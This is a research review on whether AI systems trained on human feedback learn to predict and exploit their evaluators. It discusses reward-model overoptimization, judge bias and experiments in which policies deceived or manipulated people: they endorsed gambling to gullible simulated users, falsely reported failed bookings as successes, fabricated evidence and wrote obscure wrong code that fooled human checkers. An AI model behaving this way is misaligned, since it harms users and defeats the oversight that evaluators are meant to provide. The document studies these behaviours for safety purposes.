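In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested reward models on pairs of responses in which one met a particular user's criteria and the other deliberately avoided them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the intended response in 72–76% of pairs, depending on the subject. This is limited evidence that models can predict a particular user's approval. In the main tests, the models did not see the user's profile, and Ma and colleagues attribute the above-chance scores partly to overlap between personal criteria and what people like in general. The rejected responses also received somewhat lower human ratings for helpfulness, and the researchers determined the correct answer when they constructed each pair, without asking the user to judge the responses.

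A more direct attempt uses digital twins, which are language models given detailed information about a real person and meant to answer as that person would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave both the people and the twins 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes. The average correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.20. It was 0.145 for twins given only demographic information and 0.08 for a model given no personal information.

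These correlations compare different people on the same question. Under the bell-curve assumptions of the earlier model, a correlation of 0.20 means that comparing two people's twins would correctly show which person gives the higher answer about 56% of the time. Winning one evaluator's approval is easier, because the policy has to predict which of several outputs that evaluator will like, and tastes that everyone shares help with this. Peng and colleagues note that an earlier study, which built twins from two-hour interviews, found a much higher correlation when it calculated the correlation across questions for each person. Low correlations across people therefore don't rule out useful predictions of what any one of them will approve.

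The same twins predicted groups much better. Their average answer differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues compare to the error from asking only about ten people. A model that can hardly distinguish between evaluators may still predict fairly well what they tend to approve.

### Size, capability and training data

Larger models usually predict preferences better, but training data matters more than size. When Liu and colleagues trained reward models of different sizes on the same data, increasing the size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters raised accuracy on arena votes from 65.3% to 70.6%. Their previous reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, scored 62.2%, while a new one on a base of the same family and size scored 77.3% after training on 26 million carefully selected comparisons. Older models with 70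 billion parameters had reached only 64.2%. In an early version of the project, adding 12 million unfiltered comparisons did not improve on the starting model's average score across several tests. Liu and colleagues also cite research in which predictions of objective preferences improved with scale but predictions of subjective ones did not.

The evidence on whether more capable models predict people better is mixed. GPT-5.5 came closer to the interface experts than GPT-5.4 did. But in the test of personal criteria, GPT-5.1 did no better than some open reward models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one family's 20-billion-parameter model did worse than its 7-billion-parameter one. Peng and colleagues tried several newer base models for their twins, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and found no improvement over GPT-4.1. Their best configuration reached a correlation of 0.232. Centaur,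 a version of Llama that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict human behaviour, did worse. Peng and colleagues suggest that its older base model, their formatting or the unfamiliar questions may explain this, so the result is little evidence of how Centaur would do on experiments like those it was trained on.

A more accurate predictor can be a worse training signal. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large judge that matched 79% of preferences inferred from Reddit votes on short stories, then used its verdicts to train smaller judges. At every size, smaller judges that wrote out their reasoning agreed with the large judge more often than those that answered directly. But when the researchers used the smaller judges to train story-writing models, the models trained with direct judges reached higher peak quality in seven of eight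 matched comparisons. The large judge measured that quality, so this isn't a result about human approval, and the two kinds of smaller judge were also trained differently.

### Predicting evaluators' mistakes

To exploit its evaluators, an AI must know which wrong outputs they will accept. None of the studies above measures how accurately a predictor identifies those outputs, and overall accuracy is not a substitute for that measurement.

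Suppose half of all test pairs contain one right and one wrong answer, the other half contain two wrong answers, and evaluators choose the right answer 85% of the time when there is one. A predictor that can only identify which answers are correct would match the evaluators on 85% of the first half and, by guessing, on 50% of the second, or 67.5% overall. The predictor in the best-of-16 example was about as accurate, but this one would not raise the acceptance of wrong answers, because it cannot distinguish persuasive wrong answers from unpersuasive ones.

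To measure how well a predictor predicts evaluators' mistakes, researchers need an answer key and human verdicts for the same outputs, and must score the predictor only on the wrong outputs. Liu and colleagues report separate scores for human preference and correctness, but the two tests use different pairs. The programming study by Wen and colleagues had correctness labels and human verdicts for the same outputs, but the 0.59 correlation for its two-test rule doesn't isolate the evaluators' errors.

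The closest evidence, from the digital twins, suggests that language models underestimate human error when they imitate people. On questions with objectively correct answers, the twins tended to answer perfectly where the people did not. They also failed to reproduce two well-known irrational patterns in which adding an option to a menu changes how people choose between the original ones. The twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic published experiment but none in a new one. Peng and colleagues think this is probably because the published result was in the twins' training data.

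That weakness applies mainly to explicit reasoning about evaluators. A reward model learns evaluators' mistakes from the verdicts it trains on, though it may still struggle with difficult cases. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that both reward models and judge models track human ratings less closely when responses are similar in quality or annotators disagree. But the study used open-ended requests with no single correct answer, so its hard cases involve differences in taste more than mistakes.

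### How high agreement can hide bias

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that a judge's agreement rate reveals little about the direction of its errors. The paper compares a judge's yes-or-no verdicts with the true ones and defines the judge's bias as the difference between the two average scores. If the judge agrees with the true verdicts at a rate r, its bias can be as large as 1 − r in either direction. Suppose a system deserves approval for 60% of its answers and the judge's verdicts are right 85% of the time. If the judge's errors cancel out, it will also approve 60%. If all its errors are wrongful approvals, it will approve 75%, and if all are wrongful rejections, it will approve 45%.

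The judge's bias can differ between systems, so an agreement rate of r guarantees a correct ranking of two systems only if their true scores differ by more than 2(1 − r), which is 30 percentage points at the 85% agreement in this example. Leading models often differ by only a few points. Without further assumptions, a judge would need over 99% agreement on every model to rank them reliably.

Dorner and colleagues used Llama 3 70B, which answers 79% of questions correctly on the multiple-choice test MMLU, to grade the ten best models on that test. Its ranking was far from the correct one. When a model improves by correcting a mistake it shared with the judge, the judge marks the new answer wrong. On yes-or-no questions, if every graded model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right and some that the judge gets wrong, the judge ranks the models in exactly reverse order. Statistical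 corrections that use a few true labels can remove the bias, but if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, using the judge reduces the number of true labels needed by at most half.

Measured errors often lean in one direction. GPT-5.4 gave a favourable verdict in 43% of the cases where the interface experts had not. The judges tested by Mikhailov and colleagues chose the longer response in 64.9% of comparisons, while people chose it in 60.2%. For overall quality, the gap was close to zero when the responses had similar lengths and 9.1 points when one was at least twice as long. Training a policy on such a judge can therefore reward it for writing more than people want.

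Dorner and colleagues' formal results also cover crowdworkers who judge in place of experts, so the same arithmetic applies to evaluator error. Suppose that half of a system's outputs are right and that its evaluators agree with experts 85% of the time. If the evaluators err only by accepting wrong outputs, their false positive rate is 30%. If they accept wrong outputs and reject right ones equally often, it is 15%, and if they err only by rejecting right outputs, it is zero. A reward model could match any of these groups perfectly, but only one that matched either of the first two would teach a policy that some wrong outputs win approval.

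## Experiments with simulated evaluators

Measuring how exploitation depends on a predictor's accuracy requires many predictors, a separate optimization run against each one, and thousands of judgments of the results. Paying people for these judgments is very expensive, so most such experiments replace the human evaluator with a large reward model, called the gold model. Researchers train smaller reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's choices between pairs of outputs. They then optimize a policy against a proxy and use the gold model to score the policy's outputs. Because the gold model's judgments cost almost nothing, researchers can vary the proxy's size, its training data and the amount of optimization one at a time.

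In these experiments, the gold score represents approval and the proxy score represents predicted approval. Nothing represents true quality, because nobody checks whether the gold model is right. The experiments can therefore measure how much approval an AI can gain with an imperfect predictor, but not how much of that approval is undeserved. Other experiments test exploitation more directly by simulating users who make particular mistakes.

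### How approval rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the basic design for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of a human evaluator, and trained proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters to predict its preferences. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the researchers kept a tenth of the pairs for testing. It always preferred the answer it scored higher, so its choices lacked the noise of a human's and a proxy could in principle agree with it 100% of the time.

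They optimized against each proxy with best-of-n selection and with reinforcement learning, and used the policy's KL divergence from the starting model to measure how far it had moved. For best-of-n, the KL divergence depends only on the number of candidates, n, and equals log n − (n−1)/n, using natural logarithms. The curves are simplest in terms of its square root, d = √KL, which is about 1.35 for 16 candidates and 2.4 for 1,000.

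The gold score, measured from the starting model's average, closely followed two formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. A larger α makes approval climb faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. With best-of-n, approval peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β), and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance.

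If α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-n formula, approval peaks at 1.00 with about 150 candidates. It is still 0.95 with 1,000 candidates and 0.66 with 60,000, so a developer could overshoot the peak by a wide margin and lose little. These constants are invented, but Gao and colleagues tested the formula itself over that range. They chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, then found that it still fitted with up to 60,000.

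They attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy learns to reward length and keeps rewarding it after extra length stops helping. Ordinary noise in the proxy's scores has a milder effect. In the bell-curve model of selection, it makes approval rise more slowly than the proxy score but never makes approval fall.

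Larger proxies moved the peak further out and made it higher. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for every proxy size, while β shrank smoothly as size increased. Because β appears in an exponent, a small reduction in it can have a large effect. If α is three times β, reducing β by 10% moves the peak about 40% further out and raises it by about 26%. These trends show no sign of a size at which a proxy suddenly becomes useful for winning approval, but they exclude two proxies with fewer than 3 million parameters that had barely learned to predict the gold model.

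The amount of training data did have something like a threshold, at about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model hardly better than chance, and optimizing against them gained little approval. Beyond that point, they all improved with more data. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while four times as many comparisons helped substantially. Larger proxies did not need much less data to pass the threshold, though Gao and colleagues mention that other internal results contradicted this. The threshold is where proxies begin to predict noticeably better than chance, which is still far from near-perfect prediction.

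The evaluator's approval, measured by the gold score, falls after the peak because the policy has found answers that score well only with the proxy. This fall doesn't mean the policy has started to fool its evaluator. Exploiting the evaluator's own mistakes would raise the gold score, mixed in with real improvement, and most of that exploitation would come before the peak. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the experiment leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people really want. Their example is the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object.

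The same caution applies to remedies for the fall in the gold score, since any gain they bring is a gain in approval. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that covering a distance d in k rounds, with fresh labels and a new proxy for each round, adds β × d × log k to the final gold score. A KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score for a given distance moved, so in these runs it had much the same effect as stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

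The researchers also expected a larger policy to exploit a proxy's faults sooner, but policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance. None of the models was capable enough to manipulate its proxy deliberately, and the researchers caution that the trends may not hold for models that are.

Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on recorded preferences without a separate reward model, so whatever the system learns about its evaluators is in the policy's own weights. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences used in place of the gold score. The rise and fall therefore doesn't depend on having a separate predictor. In the paper's experiments, smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length,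 but adding a correction for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### When a more accurate predictor trains a worse policy

Two proxies that predict held-out verdicts equally well do not always hold up equally well under reinforcement learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues proved this and then demonstrated it in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025). Gao and colleagues had suspected that equally accurate proxies would hold up equally well under optimization, and found weak evidence for this with best-of-n.

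Pairwise accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks outputs, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart their scores are. Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two answers. If the reward model scores them 1 and 0, training shifts the policy towards the first. Scores of 0.51 and 0.49 give the same ranking, but the policy initially shifts 50 times more slowly.

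Razin and colleagues measure this separation by reward variance, which is half the average squared difference between the scores of two outputs drawn from the policy. They prove that the time needed for any given gain in reward is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than 1 would also raise the variance, so the researchers put every reward model on a common scale. A model can still have low variance on that scale if the large differences between its scores involve outputs that the policy rarely produces.

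One consequence is that, for a simplified policy that stores a separate probability for every possible output, there is always a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly. There is also a reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but trains the policy fast, because it scores one good output much higher than everything else. The policy learns to produce that output in a time roughly inversely proportional to the output's initial probability. The predictor that recognised only the invented-citation trick was useful to a policy for the same reason.

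Razin and colleagues used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold model and Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, as the policy. They trained five proxies on the gold model's choices. Each proxy used a different mix of training pairs from the policy itself and from UltraFeedback, an existing collection of answers by other models. A sixth reward model ranked outputs exactly as the gold model did but gave them scores that were closer together.

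| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Gold model itself | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

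Training on the perfectly accurate model with squeezed scores raised the gold score significantly more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. In the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on one proxy even raised the gold score more than training on the gold score directly. Across the seven reward models, the gain in gold score after one pass had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. The negative correlation is partly due to the choice of models, since two of the seven combined perfect accuracy with low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

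In the bell-curve model, the five proxies' accuracy on the policy's outputs corresponds to correlations with the gold score of roughly 0.27 to 0.48. Training against a predictor this accurate can evidently raise approval faster than training against a perfect one, at least for a while. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell. This was most likely with proxies that did well on UltraFeedback but poorly on the policy's own outputs. A standard benchmark, which also uses other models' answers, would have ranked those proxies highest.

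High variance isn't enough either. Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies. The least accurate model had the highest variance every time and produced the largest gains in its own score, but not the largest gains in the gold score. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another. Best-of-n selection uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate predictor is always the best choice for it. The accuracy needed to win approval therefore depends partly on how the system uses its predictions.

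Raychev and colleagues found a related pattern in story-writing experiments, where judges that reasoned before answering were more accurate but usually trained worse policies. One reasoning judge's agreement with the gold judge rose from 59.7% to 82.3% during training, but an earlier version with 79.2% agreement trained a better policy than the final version.

How long the policy trained also mattered. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge 60% of the time before training and 83% after it. The policy that learned from the trained judge reached a gold rating of 803, then fell to 501 by the end of the run, when the policy that learned from the untrained judge was at 542. These are Elo ratings, which convert wins and losses in paired comparisons into points. On the usual scale, the first policy's 302-point drop means that the gold judge would prefer its stories from the peak to those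 from the end of the run about 85% of the time.

Policy size mattered here, unlike in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Under a reasoning judge, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of training, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at about step 130. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause.

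The winning stories were not necessarily good. In one of the settings where the judge answered without reasoning, 94% of the stories the policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. The gold judge compared stories in pairs and still rated this policy highly. A person who read many of these stories would probably object to the repetition, so this is one of the few results in the gold-model literature that show something like evaluator error.

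### Simulated users who reward harm

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, built mistakes into the evaluator. They call users gameable if some harmful behaviour can win their positive feedback. The policy was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model with safety training.

In each round of training, the policy talked to users simulated by a second language model, which also rated the policy's replies from 1 to 10. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and the policy trained on both sets before the next round. There was no separate reward model, so the policy had to learn the users' tendencies directly from this feedback.

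The simulated conversations came from four settings:

- In therapy talk, users described a harmful habit such as gambling, and gameable users approved of replies that encouraged it.
- In booking assistance, the policy tried to book a flight or a table, the booking tool failed, and the user could not see the error.
- In action advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and gave later replies higher ratings.
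- In political questions, users approved of replies that agreed with their views.

When all users were gameable, harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds and became more extreme. In the therapy-talk setting, the policy endorsed a pharmacist's plan to sell medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. In booking assistance, it claimed that failed bookings had gone through, much as the agent in the CUDA example learned to hide a failed installation. Three sizes of Gemma 2, another open model, also became more harmful, including the 27-billion-parameter version.

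Most real users don't want encouragement to gamble, so the researchers then mixed gameable users with others in therapy conversations. The policy saw a short profile of each user before replying. Gameable users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, while the others' profiles suggested that they made their own decisions. According to Carroll's *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, the other users rewarded replies that were kind but set limits.

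*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs* found that a policy learned to treat gameable users harmfully even when they made up only 2% of users. It treated the other 98% appropriately, or much as it had before training. The rate of harmful behaviour towards gameable users hardly depended on their share of the population, according to the researchers' post about the work. The post suggests that the number of examples matters more than the fraction, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data.

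### How accurately the policy had to sort users

To exploit users in therapy talk, an AI must predict which users are gameable and what those users approve of. Predicting what they approve of is simple, since they approve of being told to go ahead. Identifying them can be hard, depending on how rare they are.

Suppose a harmful reply gains G in approval from a gameable user and loses L with anyone else, compared with a good reply. If p is the probability that a particular user is gameable, the harmful reply pays when

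p × G > (1 − p) × L

With equal gains and losses, p has to exceed 50%. If half of all users are gameable, almost any informative cue will raise p above 50% for some users. If 2% are gameable, the odds start at 1 to 49, so a cue has to be more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among the rest. Even if the gain is ten times the loss, the cue still has to be about five times as common.

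The profiles easily met that standard because the researchers had a language model write a revealing trait for each kind of user. Williams and colleagues then tested weaker or more arbitrary cues in follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users. When the two groups differed only slightly, and only in their messages, the policy had difficulty telling them apart after one message but did so easily after two. When the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, the policy learned to target the red group, and did so faster than when profiles described users as gullible. Liking red has no obvious connection to gullibility, so the policy didn't need to understand why these users were vulnerable. The researchers think the word "gullible" may even have made the model more cautious at first.

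In the hardest version, both kinds of user opened with identical profiles and messages, so the policy could distinguish them only by how the conversation went. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with other users. If each harmful reply counts as a guess that the user is gameable, the policy was right about 77.5% of users. The 75% figure may be an underestimate, because the researchers think their harm detector could flag at most about 85% of conversations when it had no profile.

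Sorting users this accurately increased reward only because gameable users were common. If only 20 of 1,000 users were gameable, a model with the same rates would give harmful replies to 15 gameable users and 196 others. About 93% of the harmful replies would go to people who rate them badly, so training would presumably discourage such replies. Williams and colleagues likewise expect the rates to change with the share of gameable users. Exploiting a rare weakness therefore takes a very reliable cue, although moderately accurate sorting can be enough to keep exploiting a common one.

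A policy doesn't need to tell users apart to exploit a weakness they all share. In booking assistance, no user could see the tool's error, so the policy only had to learn that users rate reports of success higher than reports of failure.

The researchers also had a trained policy write out its reasoning before replying to therapy users, which it had not done in training. Occasionally it wrote openly about exploiting a user, and in one case the reasoning included a plan to validate a man's beliefs to keep him coming back. Far more often it gave reasons why the harmful advice was good for the user. Written reasoning may not reflect how a policy reaches its answer, so these passages are weak evidence that the policy used an explicit model of its users.

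### What the attempted remedies did

The first remedy was to mix standard safety examples into every round of training. Williams and colleagues found that this had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the models' results on general tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the remedy had worked. The tests weren't very informative even without the remedy, since models trained on gameable users often scored about the same as before training, and the difference disappeared when only 2% of users were gameable.

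A second remedy used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than the policy, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, a five-point harm score with a strict cut-off, and a version that used rejected conversations as negative examples. Each helped in some settings, but none was best in every setting, and substantial harm remained.

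In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, yet the policy still became harmful. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs* suggests this may have happened because slightly more indulgent replies still got better ratings among the conversations that passed, and the policy extended this pattern beyond any example it had trained on. If that is right, removing every clearly harmful example from a preference dataset would not make the dataset safe.

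In booking assistance and action advice, the filter missed subtler manipulation, even though in booking assistance it was given the failed tool call and instructed to treat hiding an error as deception. The policy stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and began to discourage users from booking. Carroll describes a user who wanted tickets for an international film festival and was warned that subtitles can be tiring. The filter was in effect a second evaluator with its own blind spots, and the policy learned to produce replies that satisfied both. Training could make manipulative replies more common once some of them passed the filter and got good ratings, so the policy did not need a detailed model of the filter.

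### Simulated mistakes and human ones

Simulated evaluators are probably easier to predict than people. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold model and the proxies shared the GPT-3 architecture, and the researchers say correlation between reward models is one reason the results might not carry over to human feedback. Raychev and colleagues built all their judges and policies on Qwen3 models. In most of the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the simulated user and the policy started from the same version of Llama. A proxy may also match a gold model's preferences because the two have similar quirks, which would make a given amount of training data look more useful than it would be with people.

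A gold model's preferences may not carry over even to a different AI judge. Raychev and colleagues had another model compare stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. The policies that the gold judge usually preferred won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference. That second judge was also a Qwen3 model. The gold judge was trained on votes on human-written stories, and nobody knows how well it matches human preferences on stories that a policy wrote to score well with it.

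The simulated users are weak evidence for a different reason, which is that the researchers decided in advance what would win their approval. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for the booking tool to always fail and for harmful choices in action advice to always turn out well in the short term. They reply that the 2% result makes realism less important, because only a small minority of real users need to behave this way. This resolves doubts about how many such users exist, but the policy also needs a cue that identifies them, and the cue has to be very strong when only one user in fifty is gameable. Real chat histories might contain such cues, and language models are good at inferring personal traits from text, but the researchers supplied the cues in these experiments, so the results cannot show how often they occur.

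Paid annotators are harder to target in this way. A policy usually has no information about the particular annotator who will judge its answer, so, as Williams and colleagues point out, it can exploit only mistakes that are common among annotators.

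## Experiments with human evaluators: wrong answers made convincing

Experiments with simulated evaluators cannot show whether people would fall for the same tricks. Wen and colleagues trained two small language models with RLHF and asked people to check the models' answers from before and after training under a time limit. Using answer keys to count the wrong answers that people accepted, they found many more after training. A later review of the code found serious faults in the training setup, so the results are hard to interpret without considering those faults.

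### Two tasks and three predictors of approval

The first task came from QuALITY, a collection of questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Wen and colleagues kept two choices for each question, the correct one and the most popular wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the correct choices. In the second task, from the programming benchmark APPS, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the problem's tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

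The model for the question task was Llama-2-7B and the one for programming was Deepseek-Coder-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters. Both first learned to imitate good examples. Reinforcement learning then optimized them against one of three predictors of approval:

- For questions, a task-specific reward model learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY answers. An earlier study had collected these verdicts without a time limit.
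- Also for questions, a general reward model learned from users' votes on Chatbot Arena.
- For programs, the reward came from the two-test rule, with the easiest tests being the ones that the initial model's programs passed most often.

Thirty-five freelancers, all native English speakers, checked the answers to questions. Most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. Ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience checked the programs. Wen and colleagues had hired more people for each task but dropped those who performed badly or worked carelessly in a training round, including some who agreed with whatever the model argued.

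Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage, which they could consult, and ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. A passage takes about 15 minutes to read, so they could only search it for evidence. They earned more for correct judgments and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. They rated their confidence that each answer was correct from 0% to 100% in steps of 25, and any rating above 50% counted as approval. The study covered 250 problems per task and took 150 hours of evaluators' time.

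### More approval without more correct answers

Approval rose in all three setups, while the share of correct answers hardly changed.

| Training signal | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
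| Programs, two-test rule | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated the last column only from problems that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so a change in which problems it failed cannot explain the increase. After the model was trained against the task-specific reward model, the evaluators' verdicts were wrong more than half the time. Evaluators were also fully confident in more of the wrong answers to questions, while for programs the increase was mainly in wrong programs that they were 75% confident in.

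The error rate rose after RLHF for most evaluators (71% with the task-specific reward model, 76% with the general one and 90% in programming), so a few gullible people did not cause the whole increase. The programming comparison included only ten people and is barely significant (p = 0.049). Evaluators also worked at least as hard after RLHF. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

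### How the answers changed

The initial question-answering model already made up evidence, but it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant, and some of the model's arguments started by defending one choice and ended by defending the other. After RLHF, the model made up evidence that evaluators found more convincing. In one case, an evaluator cited invented statistics as the reason for agreeing. The model also picked real quotations that seemed to support a wrong answer, kept its arguments consistent, and made subtler mistakes about cause and effect.

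Wrong programs from the trained model were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so evaluators gave up on following the logic and relied on tests, most of them simple. Wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first test, but the trained model's often passed all three to five that an evaluator wrote. In one example, the evaluator caught the initial model's mistake but missed the trained model's, even though the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests and the initial model's passed 58.3%.

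The policy never saw the evaluators' tests during training and did not need to know anything about the particular evaluator. A trick it learned from the two easiest official tests also worked on the evaluators' tests, probably because people's simple tests resemble each other. The two-test rule ignores readability, so it did not directly reward confusing code, even though such code made the evaluators easier to fool.

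Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe did little better than guessing on the RLHF-trained model, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. This would make sense if the RLHF-trained model had picked up persuasive habits without representing its programs as deceptive, but a probe can fail for many other reasons.

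### How accurate the two-test rule was

An evaluator's verdict had a correlation of 0.59 with the two-test rule, 0.63 with another evaluator's verdict and 0.49 with actual correctness. If the evaluators and the rule each approved half of the programs, and half were actually correct, these correlations would correspond to agreement on about 80%, 82% and 75% of programs.

A correlation of 0.59 is moderate. The rule accounts for about 35% of the variation in verdicts and doesn't depend on how a program looks, how long it is or who is judging it. Under the assumption above, it would be wrong about one program in five. Yet training against it raised acceptance of wrong programs by 18 percentage points. An increase of that size doesn't require strong optimization. In the bell-curve model of selection, if evaluators initially accept 30% of wrong answers, using a predictor of roughly this quality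 to pick the best of only two or three wrong programs could produce it.

However, the rule is very good relative to the agreement ceiling, with a correlation 94% as high as the one between two evaluators. The experiment therefore counts against the view that exploitation requires nearly perfect prediction of each verdict. It leaves open whether exploitation requires a predictor about as good as another person, because Wen and colleagues did not try a much worse one. Even if it does, that requirement offers little protection on this task, since a small pilot study and a one-line rule were enough to meet it.

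The closest thing to a comparison between predictors is a control run in which Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness and had people judge the answers to 160 of the problems. Correct answers became more common, approval rose slightly or fell, and acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than when models were trained on predictors of approval. On the question task, the control model's explanations were unconvincing and often left evaluators unsure.

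In programming, the answer key used in the control run predicted evaluators' approval only modestly worse than the two-test rule used in the main run (0.49 versus 0.59). A correct program passes every test, so it satisfies both the rule and the answer key. The two differ only when a wrong program passes the two easiest tests. The rule can therefore predict approval better than the answer key only because it helps to identify which *wrong* programs evaluators will accept, which is the information a policy needs to exploit them.

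Wen and colleagues report these correlations only for programming, so we don't know how well the two question-answering reward models predicted the evaluators. The most serious criticism of the study concerns those two models.

### Faults in the training setup

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and reran part of it. Their critique appeared in the 2026 blog track of ICLR, the machine-learning conference that had published the original paper a year earlier. They accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and Carroll had worked on the experiments with gameable users. But they argue that this training setup made misleading answers almost the only way to earn reward.

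The code cut the QuALITY passages to about 480 tokens, less than a tenth of their average length, before showing them to the policy. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to answer the questions, and in roughly 86–88% of examples they did not. This check was probably reasonably reliable, because GPT-4o answered 92–95% of the questions correctly when given the full passage. The reward models received the question, the two choices and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could judge only whether the argument sounded right.

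When Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the general reward model, the predicted reward again rose and accuracy again fell slightly. The trained policy gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already chose B for 88.5% of questions. A policy that cannot find the answer does no worse by always giving the same letter, and can then earn more reward only by defending that letter better.

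To correct the setup, they then switched to Llama 3.1 8B, which can read much longer inputs, gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, told the policy to reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the predicted reward also rose. In the original study, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

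Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result in simulation entirely to the missing text, but one of their runs makes this less certain. In that run they kept the new model and instructions but withheld the text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern did not return. They define reward hacking as predicted reward rising while accuracy falls, and accuracy had not fallen. So the change of model or instructions may have been enough to remove the pattern, although the large gain in accuracy clearly required the text. The definition also misses a policy that becomes more persuasive while its accuracy stays at chance, which they could not have detected without human evaluators, and they used none.

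The researchers also did not retrain with the task-specific reward model, which had no access to the passages either. For programming, they inspected the code and data but did not retrain with corrections. About a third of the problem descriptions were too long and were cut off at the end, and programs were limited to 384 tokens. These limits may have encouraged dense code, which is hard to check, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if they explained most of the programming result.

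The original authors replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design, because people with little time cannot check every answer against a long article, and a reward model without the article imitates their situation. They added that popular training software commonly cuts inputs short, and that many companies cannot afford to train on long ones. They had not instructed the policy to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded deception. They therefore still consider the effect on people unintended, though they concede that intention is a matter of degree.

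This defence is more convincing for the reward model than for the policy. Real annotators do skip the reading, though the evaluators in this study had the passage in front of them. But a developer has no reason to train a policy on questions it cannot answer. The original paper also described its methods as standard, without mentioning that passages were shortened or that the reward models were given no passages.

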